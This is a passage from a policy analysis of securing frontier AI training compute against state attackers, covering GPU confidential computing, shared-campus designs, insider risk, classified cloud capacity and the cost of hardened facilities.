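Confidential computing is meant to let a tenant use machines without trusting the people who run them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how it works on the H100 and later chips.

Nvidia builds a key into each GPU that lets the chip prove its identity. When the GPU starts up, it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The tenant's software runs in a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, which isolates and encrypts that machine's memory. The GPU and the tenant's driver then set up a temporary key that no one else on the server has.

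Before sending anything valuable, the tenant asks for attestation, a signed report on the hardware, its firmware and its settings. A verification service compares the report with a list of approved values. If they match, the tenant can release the key that decrypts its weights. Nvidia says this check typically happens once, at startup. The draft SL5 standard calls for continuous checks, which could catch a change made during a months-long run.

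While the program runs, the GPU encrypts everything it sends to the main processor. Each message uses a different starting value, so identical data looks different each time it is sent. Each message also carries a tag that exposes tampering. If an attacker changes a message or resends an old one, decryption fails. The keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

This design also addresses part of the management-network gap that FAI and NIST identified. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks a server's management controller from accessing tenant data and gives it only basic information about the chip's health. An administrator could still turn the server off, because Nvidia's protections do not cover attacks that only interrupt service.

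None of this protects a developer from its own staff. Nvidia now describes a version for AI labs on dedicated servers that excludes the infrastructure owner but still requires trust in the lab's own administrators. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes a partial remedy, machine images that a customer can configure to shut out its own administrators too. A training team might find that hard to work with, because its engineers need to investigate failures.

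### Where the protection stops

Today's protection suits one server better than a large cluster. On Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, which AWS and Microsoft have announced for their classified clouds, the links between GPUs in a protected eight-GPU server are unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts those links, but Nertney and Mandakolathur report a limit of eight GPUs per virtual machine. A run on 10,000 GPUs would therefore need at least 1,250 protected virtual machines constantly exchanging data.

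Training clusters usually let network cards read GPU memory directly, which is much faster than sending the data through the main processor. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, noted that Nvidia's confidential mode blocked outside devices from doing this. They thought Nvidia might have to change the mode to make protected computing across many servers efficient.

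The draft SL5 standard raises a more basic objection, which is that Blackwell depends on the server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD. If an attacker breaks that processor's protected environment, the GPU's protection could fail too. The draft points to a possible alternative in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require tenants to trust the main processor.

In its paper, Nvidia promises protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as a device that taps the connection between chips, but not against "sophisticated" ones. An intelligence service would presumably use the sophisticated kind. Petrie and Aarne describe one in which an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks a firmware signature, so that it accepts software it should reject.

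Outsiders also have trouble checking the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study of Nvidia's system, found it proprietary and highly complex. The researchers had to reconstruct how it works before they could test it, and they reported their security findings to Nvidia.

Newer chips fix some of these problems. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform was in production by June 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. It extends the protected environment from one server to a whole rack. A rack holds 72 GPUs, so a 10,000-GPU run would still span 139 racks. Nvidia has a method for protecting work across several machines, but verifying dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system is a challenge, according to the description of an Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026).

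The draft's objection about the main processor seems to apply to Vera Rubin too. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports a briefing in which Nvidia credited the rack-wide protection to a feature of its new Vera processor. Nvidia at least designs both chips now, so it can fix flaws in either. Its promises still do not appear to cover sophisticated physical attacks.

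Hardware that resists those attacks is probably years away. Petrie and Aarne propose sealed enclosures that reveal tampering or permanently disable the chip. They estimate that security hardware built into accelerators would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work, or between 2030 and 2034 if one started today. They think enclosures added to existing chips could arrive sooner but might be easier to remove.

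Until chips can withstand physical attacks, rival developers have to be separated by walls. A rival's technician in the same hall could get close enough to attempt such an attack, while one in another building would first have to pass guards and a locked door.

### Three developers on one campus

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each want 10,000 accelerators on one campus. An independent company runs the site, and each developer gets its own hall. The most sensible division of costs and controls would look roughly like this:

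| The campus provides once | Each developer needs its own |
|---|---|
| Land, outer fence, guards and vehicle checks | Hall walls, mantraps, alarms and shielding |
| Power supply and backup generators | Power distribution and cooling equipment in the hall |
| Inspection of new machines | Accelerators, storage, and training and management networks |
| Staff who look for flaws in common firmware and software | Encryption keys and attestation checks |
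| Test attacks on the site | Staging area for incoming data and a transfer point for drives |
| Background investigations to a common standard | Administrators and monitoring of its own systems |

Most of the fixed costs are in the campus column, so sharing those items saves money. Each developer should have its own transfer point, even though a shared one would be cheaper. Staff at a shared point would see what data each developer brings in, and could give one developer's drive to another by mistake.

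Each hall would also need some of its own security staff. The draft SL5 standard has a two-person rule, and filling both positions for all 168 hours of a week takes 8.4 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. One shared hall would therefore need eight or nine people, and three halls would need about 25. Their salaries would be small compared with the price of 30,000 accelerators, but people who can pass the vetting and understand the equipment are scarce.

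Shared inspection saves a lot of expert time, but a dishonest inspector could tamper with machines for all three developers. The operator could reduce this risk by assigning machines to developers at random after inspection, so the inspector could not target a particular developer. Each developer could also retest a sample of the machines.

Separate halls make it harder to lend spare capacity. If developer A finished a run early, developer B could use A's accelerators only by entering A's hall or connecting the two networks. With dedicated clusters in one hall, the operator could reassign machines more easily, but it would have to erase their storage and check their firmware each time.

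### What one compromised administrator could do

A foreign intelligence service might recruit one of the operator's administrators. On ordinary virtual servers, an administrator with full control of the hypervisor could read the memory of every tenant on the machines they manage. With Nitro or confidential computing, the administrator should be able to interrupt tenants' work but not read it. All three developers would then rely on the same protective software, so a serious flaw in it could expose all of their weights.

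Dedicated clusters keep tenants off each other's servers, but an administrator could still attack through the management network. If one team looks after all the clusters, a spy on that team could try to install malicious firmware in each of them. Confidential computing should block the simpler versions of this attack, because the GPU rejects firmware that Nvidia has not signed. The operator could limit the damage further by assigning each administrator to one tenant and giving each cluster its own management network.

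If each developer ran its own machines in a separate hall, the operator's administrator would have no login that could be used to steal weights, but could still cut the power to all three halls or help someone get into one. A corrupt administrator employed by A could steal A's weights but would have no special access to B's or C's. The draft's rule that two people must approve operations on weights would help in every design, provided that the spy doesn't control the approval system.

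The size of the team matters as much as the design, because separation helps each developer most when it also reduces the number of people with access. Under the earlier assumption that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a spy in a given year, a common team of 30 has about a 0.3 percent chance of including a spy, who could threaten all three models. If the operator splits the same 30 people into three teams of ten, each developer's risk falls to about 0.1 percent. If each developer instead hires its own 30, its risk is still 0.3 percent, but a spy at a rival no longer threatens its model.

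### One large target or one strong defense

The best argument against a shared campus is that an attacker could steal three developers' models in one operation. RAND thinks a leading cyber power can mount a handful of top-priority operations a year, and attacking three separate, well-defended sites might use up most of them. The attacker could also put more resources into attacking a shared campus, because the reward would be larger. Recruiting a guard or learning the floor plan would help against all three developers. A saboteur who disabled the power supply could halt all three companies' training at once.

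The best argument for sharing a facility is that a thief may need only one frontier model and will take it from the weakest site. If three separate sites each have an independent 10 percent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance that at least one loses its model is about 27 percent. A single campus with the same 10 percent chance would be much less likely to lose anything, but a theft there might take all three models. The chance of losing all three from separate sites would be 0.1 percent.

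Which matters more depends on how much a thief gains from a second and third model. If the three are about equally capable, the first theft probably does most of the damage to national security, which favors the campus. But that advantage would disappear if attackers put so much more effort into the campus that the chance of a theft there rose above 27 percent. Public data isn't good enough to show whether it would. Each developer would also care mainly about its own model, and one that already has an excellent site might be worse off on the campus.

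Separate halls make the campus safer, because a thief who gets into one hall still has to break into the others. Dedicated clusters run by one team of administrators lose much of that benefit, so a campus built that way would bring the targets together without concentrating its defenses to the same degree.

Developers could also share many defenses without sharing a site. *AI Security Priorities* ranks partnerships between government and AI companies sixth in importance among AI security measures, because they could pay for protection that no organization could achieve alone. Joint funding for chip inspection, code review, staff vetting and test attacks could serve three separate sites almost as well as one campus. Guards, shielding and power would cost more at three sites, but an attacker would need three operations to compromise them all.

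## How much training the regions could hold

The campus in the last example, with 10,000 accelerators for each of three developers, would be small by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, and nothing public suggests that any classified region has that many today. AWS plans an expansion that could in principle support a few runs of that size. However, the new capacity will probably take years to arrive and be spread over several places, and government customers will have first claim on it.

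### What the regions probably hold today

AWS and Microsoft do not publish how many accelerators they have installed in their classified regions, so outsiders can only make rough estimates from other figures, such as spending. The Pentagon had committed $564 million to AWS under JWCC by about September 2026, or roughly $150 million a year. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, renting one accelerator for a year costs about $26,000. At that rate, $150 million would rent about 5,700 accelerators for a year, or fewer if the Pentagon bought anything else from AWS.

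The real number could be higher, because the intelligence agencies buy through a separate contract and do not publish what they spend, and AWS may have installed machines ahead of demand. Even so, the regions seem much more likely to hold a few thousand accelerators, or perhaps the low tens of thousands, than 100,000.

### The AWS expansion plan

In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for AWS's US government customers. The new data centers would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across the Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction to begin in 2026. Amazon called this the first infrastructure of its kind built specifically for the US government, which suggests that the existing regions were designed for more general computing.

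The 1.3 gigawatts can't all be counted as classified capacity, because GovCloud is unclassified and Amazon has not published how it will divide the total. GovCloud could well get the largest share, since new chips usually arrive there first. Bisnow noted at the time that Amazon had disclosed no construction details, and AWS does not appear to have named a site or confirmed that work has begun since then.

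AWS and Nvidia gave a more specific figure in a joint announcement on August 26, 2026, described in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026). They plan to install 100,000 GPUs on secure AWS infrastructure for government work at IL6 and above. Amazon gives no sites or dates for these GPUs and does not say whether they count toward the 1.3 gigawatts. In the same announcement, AWS said it would add 2 million Nvidia GPUs across its global infrastructure in 2027 and 2028, 20 times as many as in the classified plan.

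If AWS put all 100,000 GPUs in one place and kept agencies from using them, the cluster would roughly match the one that trained GPT-6 Astra. Both conditions are unlikely, because the companies speak of "AI factories" in the plural and intend the GPUs for federal and national security work.

Microsoft, Google and Oracle do not appear to have announced comparable classified capacity. Oracle comes closest with Solstice, which it is developing with Nvidia and the Department of Energy at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Nvidia says Solstice will have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs and be the department's largest AI supercomputer for scientific discovery. Solstice is a research machine, not a classified cloud region, but it would give the government experience hosting a frontier-scale cluster.

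### The largest campuses and runs

The best public data on large AI sites comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch measures IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment itself. It also converts different chips into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed these as the five largest:

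| Campus | Owner | IT power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 megawatts | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 megawatts | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 megawatts | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 megawatts | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 megawatts | 769,000 |

These are estimates, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. They also go out of date quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle.

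Amazon does not say whether its 1.3 gigawatts includes cooling and other overhead. AWS data centers draw 1.14 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, by the company's own figure, cited in EconoTimes' *AWS Reworks Expansion to Add Data Center Capacity in About One Year*. If the 1.3 gigawatts includes overhead, about 1,140 megawatts would be left for computing. The entire expansion, for every government customer at every level, would then be slightly smaller than Colossus 2 is today. OpenAI alone added 1.3 gigawatts during 2025, growing from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

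A single training run usually uses only part of a campus, because the owner also runs experiments and serves customers there. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that another 400,000 GPUs were coming next, but he did not say that one run would use them all. The Next Web (2026) points out that Nvidia has a commercial interest in such announcements.

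Some serious models can be trained on smaller clusters. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1, the base of its MAI-Thinking-1 model, on 8,192 GPUs at one site, according to Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on AI supercomputers. That is less than a tenth as many as OpenAI used for Astra.

### How many runs would fit

The number of accelerators a site can support is its total power divided by the power each accelerator needs, including its share of the server, network and cooling:

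number of accelerators = facility power / facility power per accelerator

The 1.3-gigawatt expansion would support 650,000 accelerators at 2 kilowatts each. That rate can be checked against two sets of figures for OpenAI's Abilene campus. Glenn K. Lockwood gives 200 megawatts for 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in the first two buildings, or 2 kilowatts each. IntuitionLabs gives 1.2 gigawatts for more than 450,000 GPUs across the full campus, or about 2.7 kilowatts each. The higher figure probably includes more cooling and spare capacity. At that rate, the expansion would support about 490,000 accelerators.

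The table shows how many runs of 100,000 accelerators, each about the size of Astra's, could happen at once. Where it gives a range, the lower number is based on 2.7 kilowatts per accelerator and the higher one on 2. The columns matter because the draft SL5 standard would require each weight enclave to be at a single site. AWS has four classified regions, so twelve sites would mean three data centers per region.

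| Classified share of the 1.3 gigawatts | Accelerators | One site | Two equal sites | Four equal sites | Twelve equal sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 163,000–217,000 | 1–2 | 0–2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 244,000–325,000 | 2–3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 488,000–650,000 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 4 | 0 |

How AWS spreads the machines matters about as much as how many it buys. If it divides each region among separate data centers, as it usually does, a run of Astra's size would not fit anywhere, even if all the capacity were classified. A run of 400,000 accelerators would fit only if all the capacity were classified and in one place.

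Smaller runs are much easier to place. With a third of the capacity classified and spread over twelve sites, the regions would still have room for 12 to 24 runs the size of Microsoft's.

The classified share could also be below a third. The 100,000 GPUs in the August plan would need 200 to 267 megawatts, or 15 to 21 percent of the total. If they are most of what AWS installs for classified work, even the estimate in the top row of the table is too high.

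The amount of training also depends on the type of chip, because Amazon plans to use its own Trainium accelerators as well as Nvidia's. Epoch's figures imply about 790 H100 equivalents per megawatt of IT power at New Carlisle, where Amazon presumably uses mostly Trainium, and about 1,240 at Abilene. A megawatt of Trainium would therefore do roughly a third less training than a megawatt of Blackwell GPUs, although newer Trainium chips may narrow the gap.

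### Why developers would get less than this

Government users come first because Amazon is building the capacity for them. It counts more than 11,000 government agencies among its customers. The NNSA's new cloud for nuclear weapons work and the cleared contractors who now rent in the Secret regions add to the demand. If half the expansion were classified, one run of Astra's size would take 31 to 41 percent of that half for months. An agency that relies on a model for daily operations could not easily wait for the run to finish.

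Developers could not rely on the older accredited buildings either. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) notes that current AI racks need liquid cooling and far more electricity than earlier ones, so older data centers may need major upgrades to hold them. AWS's oldest classified regions are about a decade old. Running new coolant pipes and power lines into an accredited room means cutting through walls that officials have already approved, so building a new hall may be simpler.

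New halls need power, which is scarce. The International Energy Agency has warned that grid limits could delay around 20 percent of planned data center projects, according to OKDiario. AWS says it frees up 750 megawatts a year at facilities it already owns by changing how it routes power and places customers' work. That figure covers the whole company, and AWS has less freedom to move work in a classified region because it cannot shift those customers to an ordinary building.

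The government also controls some electricity that it could direct to a secure site. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of about $250 billion that would let OpenAI lease a campus on federally owned land in Ohio. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which AI company would get the electricity. Officials with that much influence over a site could presumably ask for part of it to meet classified standards, though there is no sign that they have.

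### Building times and a moving target

Ordinary AI data centers go up quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build. An earlier Epoch analysis, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, found that sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, based partly on companies' own projections. Epoch AI starts counting when it sees work on the land or in permits, so these figures exclude the time spent finding a site and securing power.

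On December 3, 2026, AWS said it could now bring new capacity online in about a year, down from about 30 months. It does this by having factories complete about half of the electrical and mechanical assembly while crews prepare the site. The one-year figure is for a single data center room, not a whole campus.

No public figure exists for how long accreditation takes at a classified site of this size. Some of the work can happen during construction, but Microsoft's finished Top Secret buildings still had to wait for approval. A reasonable guess is that accreditation adds six months to a year. If AWS broke ground in mid-2026 and builds at the pace Epoch describes, the first rooms could open in late 2027 or 2028, and most of the expansion would be ready for classified work in 2029.

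Frontier training runs will have grown by then. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train frontier language models has increased fivefold each year since 2020. Better chips and longer runs account for part of that growth, but power use is also rising fast. According to Epoch's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the power needed for the largest runs grows at the same rate, a run that needs 200 to 267 megawatts today would need about 1.1 to 1.4 gigawatts in two years. The whole AWS expansion could then hold at most one such run.

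Growth may slow before then. Epoch expects the largest campus by 2028 to be Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts of IT power, less than twice the size of Colossus 2 today. But Huang's 400,000 GPUs would already need 800 to 1,070 megawatts, so a planner should assume a leading run in 2028 or 2029 will need roughly a gigawatt.

### How many developers each option could hold

Developers who rent in the existing regions probably could not train a frontier model there before 2028, even with the government's permission. After that, whether they could depends on how much capacity the agencies leave free. If half the expansion were classified and developers could use a quarter of that half, they would have 61,000 to 81,000 accelerators. That is too few for one run of Astra's size but enough for seven to nine runs the size of Microsoft's, provided each fits within a single site. The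 expansion could therefore suit several smaller developers, but it would already be too small for the leading ones when it opened.

A new accredited region could put all its power in one place. A one-gigawatt campus started in early 2027 would probably be accredited and ready in late 2029 or early 2030. It would have room for 375,000 to 500,000 accelerators, enough for three to five developers with runs of Astra's size. But if a leading run needs 400,000 accelerators by then, the campus would have room for at most one developer. Three developers with runs that large would need about three gigawatts, more than any campus on Epoch's list of planned sites.

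Smaller developers would again be easier to accommodate. A 100-megawatt region could hold four to six training runs the size of Microsoft's, and a builder would be much more likely to find that much power at one site. CoreWeave's plan to run its cloud in accredited buildings might produce something of this size, though private developers could use it only if the company opened it to them.

Private facilities could serve the most developers soonest, because each company could build on a campus it already uses. The five largest campuses serve at least five developers: SpaceXAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. A developer that began in early 2027 and matched AWS's new pace could have its first rooms in 2028, though probably without the tamper-resistant chips that the draft SL5 standard requires. An isolated hall for 100,000 accelerators would take 17 to 22 percent of the power at a campus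 like Abilene. At 400,000, the isolated part would take two-thirds to nine-tenths of the power, and the developer would have to serve most of its customers from elsewhere.

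## What hardened training compute would cost and who would pay

Nobody publishes a price for training a frontier model in a facility built to stop state attackers, so an estimate has to start from component costs. An ordinary AI data center costs roughly $40 billion per gigawatt, mostly for chips. Under the assumptions below, security would add between a third and three-fifths to a large developer's yearly computing bill, depending on how many developers share the site. With three developers, about half the extra cost would come from accelerators that sit idle or do less useful work, and much less from walls and guards.

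### The price of an ordinary gigawatt

In October 2026 the brokerage Bernstein estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). The most expensive version uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, with $26.8 billion for the racks of chips and $12.7 billion for everything else, including $4.5 billion for land and buildings. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, also puts the figure at almost $40 billion.

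These estimates change quickly. Four months earlier, Bernstein had put a gigawatt of Vera Rubin at about $47 billion (卜, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*). Bernstein has since lowered its assumptions about memory prices and storage. For the older Blackwell generation, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia.

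The cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead.

| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025, server power only | $44 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2025, whole facility | About $30 billion |
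| Bernstein, 2025, Blackwell | $35 billion |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion |
| Bernstein, June 2026, Vera Rubin | $47 billion |
| Bernstein, October 2026, five chip designs | $34.6–39.5 billion |
| AWS's plan for government regions | Up to $38 billion |

The last row divides the $50 billion in AWS's expansion plan by its 1.3 gigawatts. Comparing the result with commercial prices does not give a reliable security premium, because the premium is plus 28 percent or minus 13 percent depending on which of Epoch AI's commercial figures is used.

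Amazon promised "up to" $50 billion, so that figure is a ceiling. If the company spent $40 billion on the same capacity, the cost would be $31 billion per gigawatt. The plan mixes unclassified GovCloud with the Secret and Top Secret regions. If a third of the capacity were classified and cost 20 percent more to build, the average cost would rise by less than 7 percent, or about $2.6 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein's estimate for a single chip design changed by three times that amount between June and October.

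### Walls and shielding

The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives a rough method for pricing SCIFs. It starts with the cost per square foot of an ordinary office building and adds multiples of that base cost. For a large US site, SCIF construction adds 0.7 times the base cost, or 1.4 times if the building needs electromagnetic shielding. Security during construction, including people who watch the builders, adds another 0.8 to 1.3 times. Together, these add 1.5 to 2.7 times the base cost.

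The Pentagon's current estimating guide, *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026), uses $503 per square foot for an ordinary administrative building in a worked example. At that rate, the SCIF premium would be about $750 to $1,360 per square foot.

The premium for a one-gigawatt site depends on how much of the site has to be a SCIF. Bernstein's model has 3,557 Vera Rubin racks per gigawatt. If each rack and its share of the aisles take up 100 square feet, the data halls cover about 356,000 square feet, and the premium is $270 million to $480 million. If a whole campus of three million square feet had to be a SCIF, the premium would be $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion. Both floor areas are assumptions. The premium ranges from less than 1 percent to about 10 percent of Bernstein's construction cost, so a builder could save a lot by keeping the SCIF small.

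The Corps' guidance expired in 2014 and covers offices, not halls of liquid-cooled machines. Its figure may be too high, since Area Development, a trade magazine, puts the entire cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. But the rules have become stricter, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes the latest changes to the SCIF standards, aimed largely at radio and electromagnetic spying, as the biggest since 2010. The base price is also incomplete, because the Pentagon's standard unit costs exclude cybersecurity and the installation of intrusion detection systems, according to a companion guide from DoD (2026).

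### Guards, operators and a second set of software

The cost of cleared staff for a classified region is not public, but even a generous estimate is small compared with the cost of the servers. It takes 4.2 people to fill one post around the clock, so 20 guard posts and 40 technical posts would need 252 people. At $300,000 each, they would cost about $76 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs $8.5 billion a year in total, including construction spread over its useful life. The cleared staff would add less than 1 percent to that, though finding them could be a bigger problem than the expense.

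Neither AWS nor Microsoft publishes the cost of running the duplicate control software that an air gap requires. AWS's GovCloud price lists offer a hint, because GovCloud is also separate from the commercial service, though it is unclassified and connected to the internet.

| Eight-GPU machine, price per hour | Commercial US regions | GovCloud | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $98.84 | $102.96 | 4.2% |
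| Nvidia B300 | $112.32 | $117.00 | 4.2% |

These prices come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* as of August 2026. On the same list, an H100 machine is priced 10 percent higher in Virginia than in London, so the government premium is smaller than some ordinary differences between regions. The premium is larger for general computing: CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-West)* puts that region's average prices 10 percent above those in AWS's cheapest region, and its *GovCloud (US-East)* puts the eastern region's 17.8 percent above them.

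At list prices, 100,000 B200s for 90 days would cost $2.67 billion in a commercial region and $2.78 billion in GovCloud. No developer would buy a run this way, since AWS (2026) sells these GovCloud reservations in blocks of at most 64 machines, or 512 GPUs, for up to six months. List prices are also a poor guide to cost. AWS charges $10.58 an hour for each GPU in its GB200 systems, while Bernstein estimates that owning and running one costs $1.77 an hour. GovCloud's 4 percent markup may reflect what government customers will accept more than the cost of running a separate cloud.

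The list has no prices for the Secret or Top Secret regions. These regions presumably cost more to run than GovCloud, so 4 percent is best treated as a minimum.

### Accelerators that wait

Delay costs far more than guards. Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them, and switching them off saves only the electricity. theCUBE Research puts energy at about 7 percent of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model. A gigawatt of idle computing capacity would therefore still cost about $7.9 billion a year, or $660 million a month.

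Using modeling, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that starting a year late would cost a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million in value over its life. If the loss scaled in proportion to capacity, it would be more than $5 billion for a gigawatt. The two figures measure different things, but both exceed the highest estimate for SCIF construction.

A builder can avoid much of the cost of waiting by installing the chips last. Epoch AI spreads capital costs over time at 13 percent a year for buildings and 24 percent for servers and networks. At the building rate, Bernstein's $12.7 billion for buildings, power and cooling would cost about $0.8 billion during a six-month wait. With the chips installed, the same wait would cost about $4 billion. But officials may want to examine the installed cluster, and chip deliveries are hard to reschedule.

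Columbia Business School estimates that construction costs roughly $11 million per megawatt without chips, so a 200-megawatt hall would cost $2.2 billion. If no developer rented the hall, it would lose about $290 million a year, or nearly $1.6 billion a year if the operator had already filled it with accelerators.

The hardest cost to estimate is that of slower research, as researchers wait for signed code and forgo some experiments. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for security standards designed to preserve productivity, but nobody has yet measured the loss in a working facility. A loss of 10 percent of accelerator time would cost $850 million a year per gigawatt.

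A developer that fell six months behind would also have a less valuable secret for the facility to protect, because models become cheaper to reproduce over time. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that by 2026, a model that had cost tens of millions of dollars to train three years earlier could be reproduced for less than $10 million.

### What Australia is paying

The clearest public price for an entire top secret cloud comes from Australia. In July 2024 its government announced that AWS would build one for at least A$2 billion (about US$1.3 billion) over ten years, according to Breaking Defense (2024). A local AWS subsidiary is to build three data centers. Startup Daily reports that they are due to open in 2027 and expects operating expenses to add billions more. iTnews' later report, *ASD signs $70 million AWS cloud contract*, still put the project at A$2 billion or more.

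The contract works out at about $130 million a year, which on Epoch AI's figures would pay for only 15 megawatts of AI data center, so it can't be used to price frontier training. It is a better guide to the minimum a government must spend on an accredited region with separate buildings, cleared staff and a private copy of the cloud software. Ten intelligence agencies will share the region with the defense department, according to the Office of National Intelligence's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud*, so no single agency has to justify the whole expense.

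The project also had trouble finding a builder. Microsoft withdrew from an earlier version in 2022 after around 18 months of negotiations, according to Capital Brief's *The long and winding road to Amazon’s $2 billion ‘top secret cloud’*. Experts quoted in Brookes's *Australia’s Top Secret cloud and the battle for sovereignty* doubted that AWS could meet the 2027 date or that enough people had the security clearances to build and run the cloud.

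### What one, three or six developers would pay

The yearly security cost for each developer on a shared site is

cost per developer = F/n + v

where *F* is the fixed cost that all of them share, *n* is the number of developers, and *v* is what each has to pay for itself. Here *v* is a sum of money, not a rate per dollar of computing.

Suppose each developer uses 200 megawatts of servers, enough for roughly 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. On Epoch AI's figures, its ordinary computing bill is $1.7 billion a year. Let *F* be $500 million a year for guards, chip inspection, flaw hunting, vetting and test attacks. That is a guess, and nearly four times the yearly value of the Australian contract. The assumptions for *v* are:

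| Each developer's own security cost | Per year |
|---|---|
| SCIF construction of its hall, about $400 million spread over time | $50 million |
| Duplicate software operations, 4 percent of the computing bill | $70 million |
| 100 cleared staff of its own | $30 million |
| Slower research, 10 percent of accelerator time | $170 million |
| Total (*v*) | $320 million |

If accreditation left the accelerators idle for six months, the developer would lose about another $790 million, or roughly $160 million a year when spread over the hardware's five-year life.

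| | One developer | Three developers | Six developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cost, *F/n* | $500 million | $167 million | $83 million |
| Own cost, *v* | $320 million | $320 million | $320 million |
| Security cost without delay | $820 million | $487 million | $403 million |
| Six-month delay | $160 million | $160 million | $160 million |
| Total | $980 million | $647 million | $563 million |
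| Share of computing bill | 58% | 38% | 33% |

Most of the savings from sharing come with the first few developers. Going from one developer to three saves each $333 million a year, while going from three to six saves each another $83 million. Six developers would also need 1.2 gigawatts of server power in one place, about as much as the largest AI campus has today. In practice *F* would grow somewhat with the site, which would reduce the savings further.

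In the model's rough comparison, a developer that built a private facility alone and skipped accreditation would pay $820 million. Three developers sharing a new accredited region would each pay less, unless accreditation kept their accelerators idle for more than about a year, because the delay would then cost more than sharing saved. The private builder would, however, get less help from the government. The model cannot estimate the cost of renting in an existing region because the provider has not said what it would charge, although the government has already paid for much of *F*.

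Changing one assumption at a time, for three developers, gives these results:

| Assumption | Range tested | Cost per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator time lost to slower research | 5–25% | $562–902 million |
| Accreditation delay with chips installed | 0–12 months | $487–807 million |
| Shared fixed cost, *F* | $250 million–$1 billion | $563–813 million |
| Duplicate software operations | 4–10% | $647–747 million |
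| SCIF construction, from halls only to whole campus | $7–106 million a year | $604–703 million |

Slower research is the largest cost, followed closely by delay. A developer can reduce the cost of delay by installing its chips late, but its research would be slower for as long as it used the site. Both costs depend on how long chips stay useful. If the equipment lasts only three years, Epoch AI's figure for yearly cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion per gigawatt, which would make every wasted hour about 50 percent more expensive.

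Small developers need a different formula. A developer that trains on 8,192 GPUs, as Microsoft did for MAI-Base-1, would have a computing bill of about $140 million a year. Even with six developers on the site, an equal share of *F* would add $83 million to that. If three large and three small developers instead split *F* in proportion to their computing bills, each small one would pay about $13 million and each large one $154 million. Each large developer would owe $167 million without the small ones, so the large developers would have a financial reason to let them in.

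Over time the largest developers will have less to gain from sharing. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. If a developer's computing bill grew at that rate next year, from $1.7 billion to about $6 billion, the whole of *F* would fall from 29 percent of the bill to about 8 percent.

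### Who pays, and who is left with empty halls

Someone has to pay for the site before anyone knows how much of it developers will use. The funding arrangement determines who loses money if developers use less than expected.

| Way of paying | Who pays for the security | Who bears the risk of unused capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Users' fees, charged by the hour | Developers | The provider |
| Users' fees with a minimum purchase | Developers | Developers, up to the minimum |
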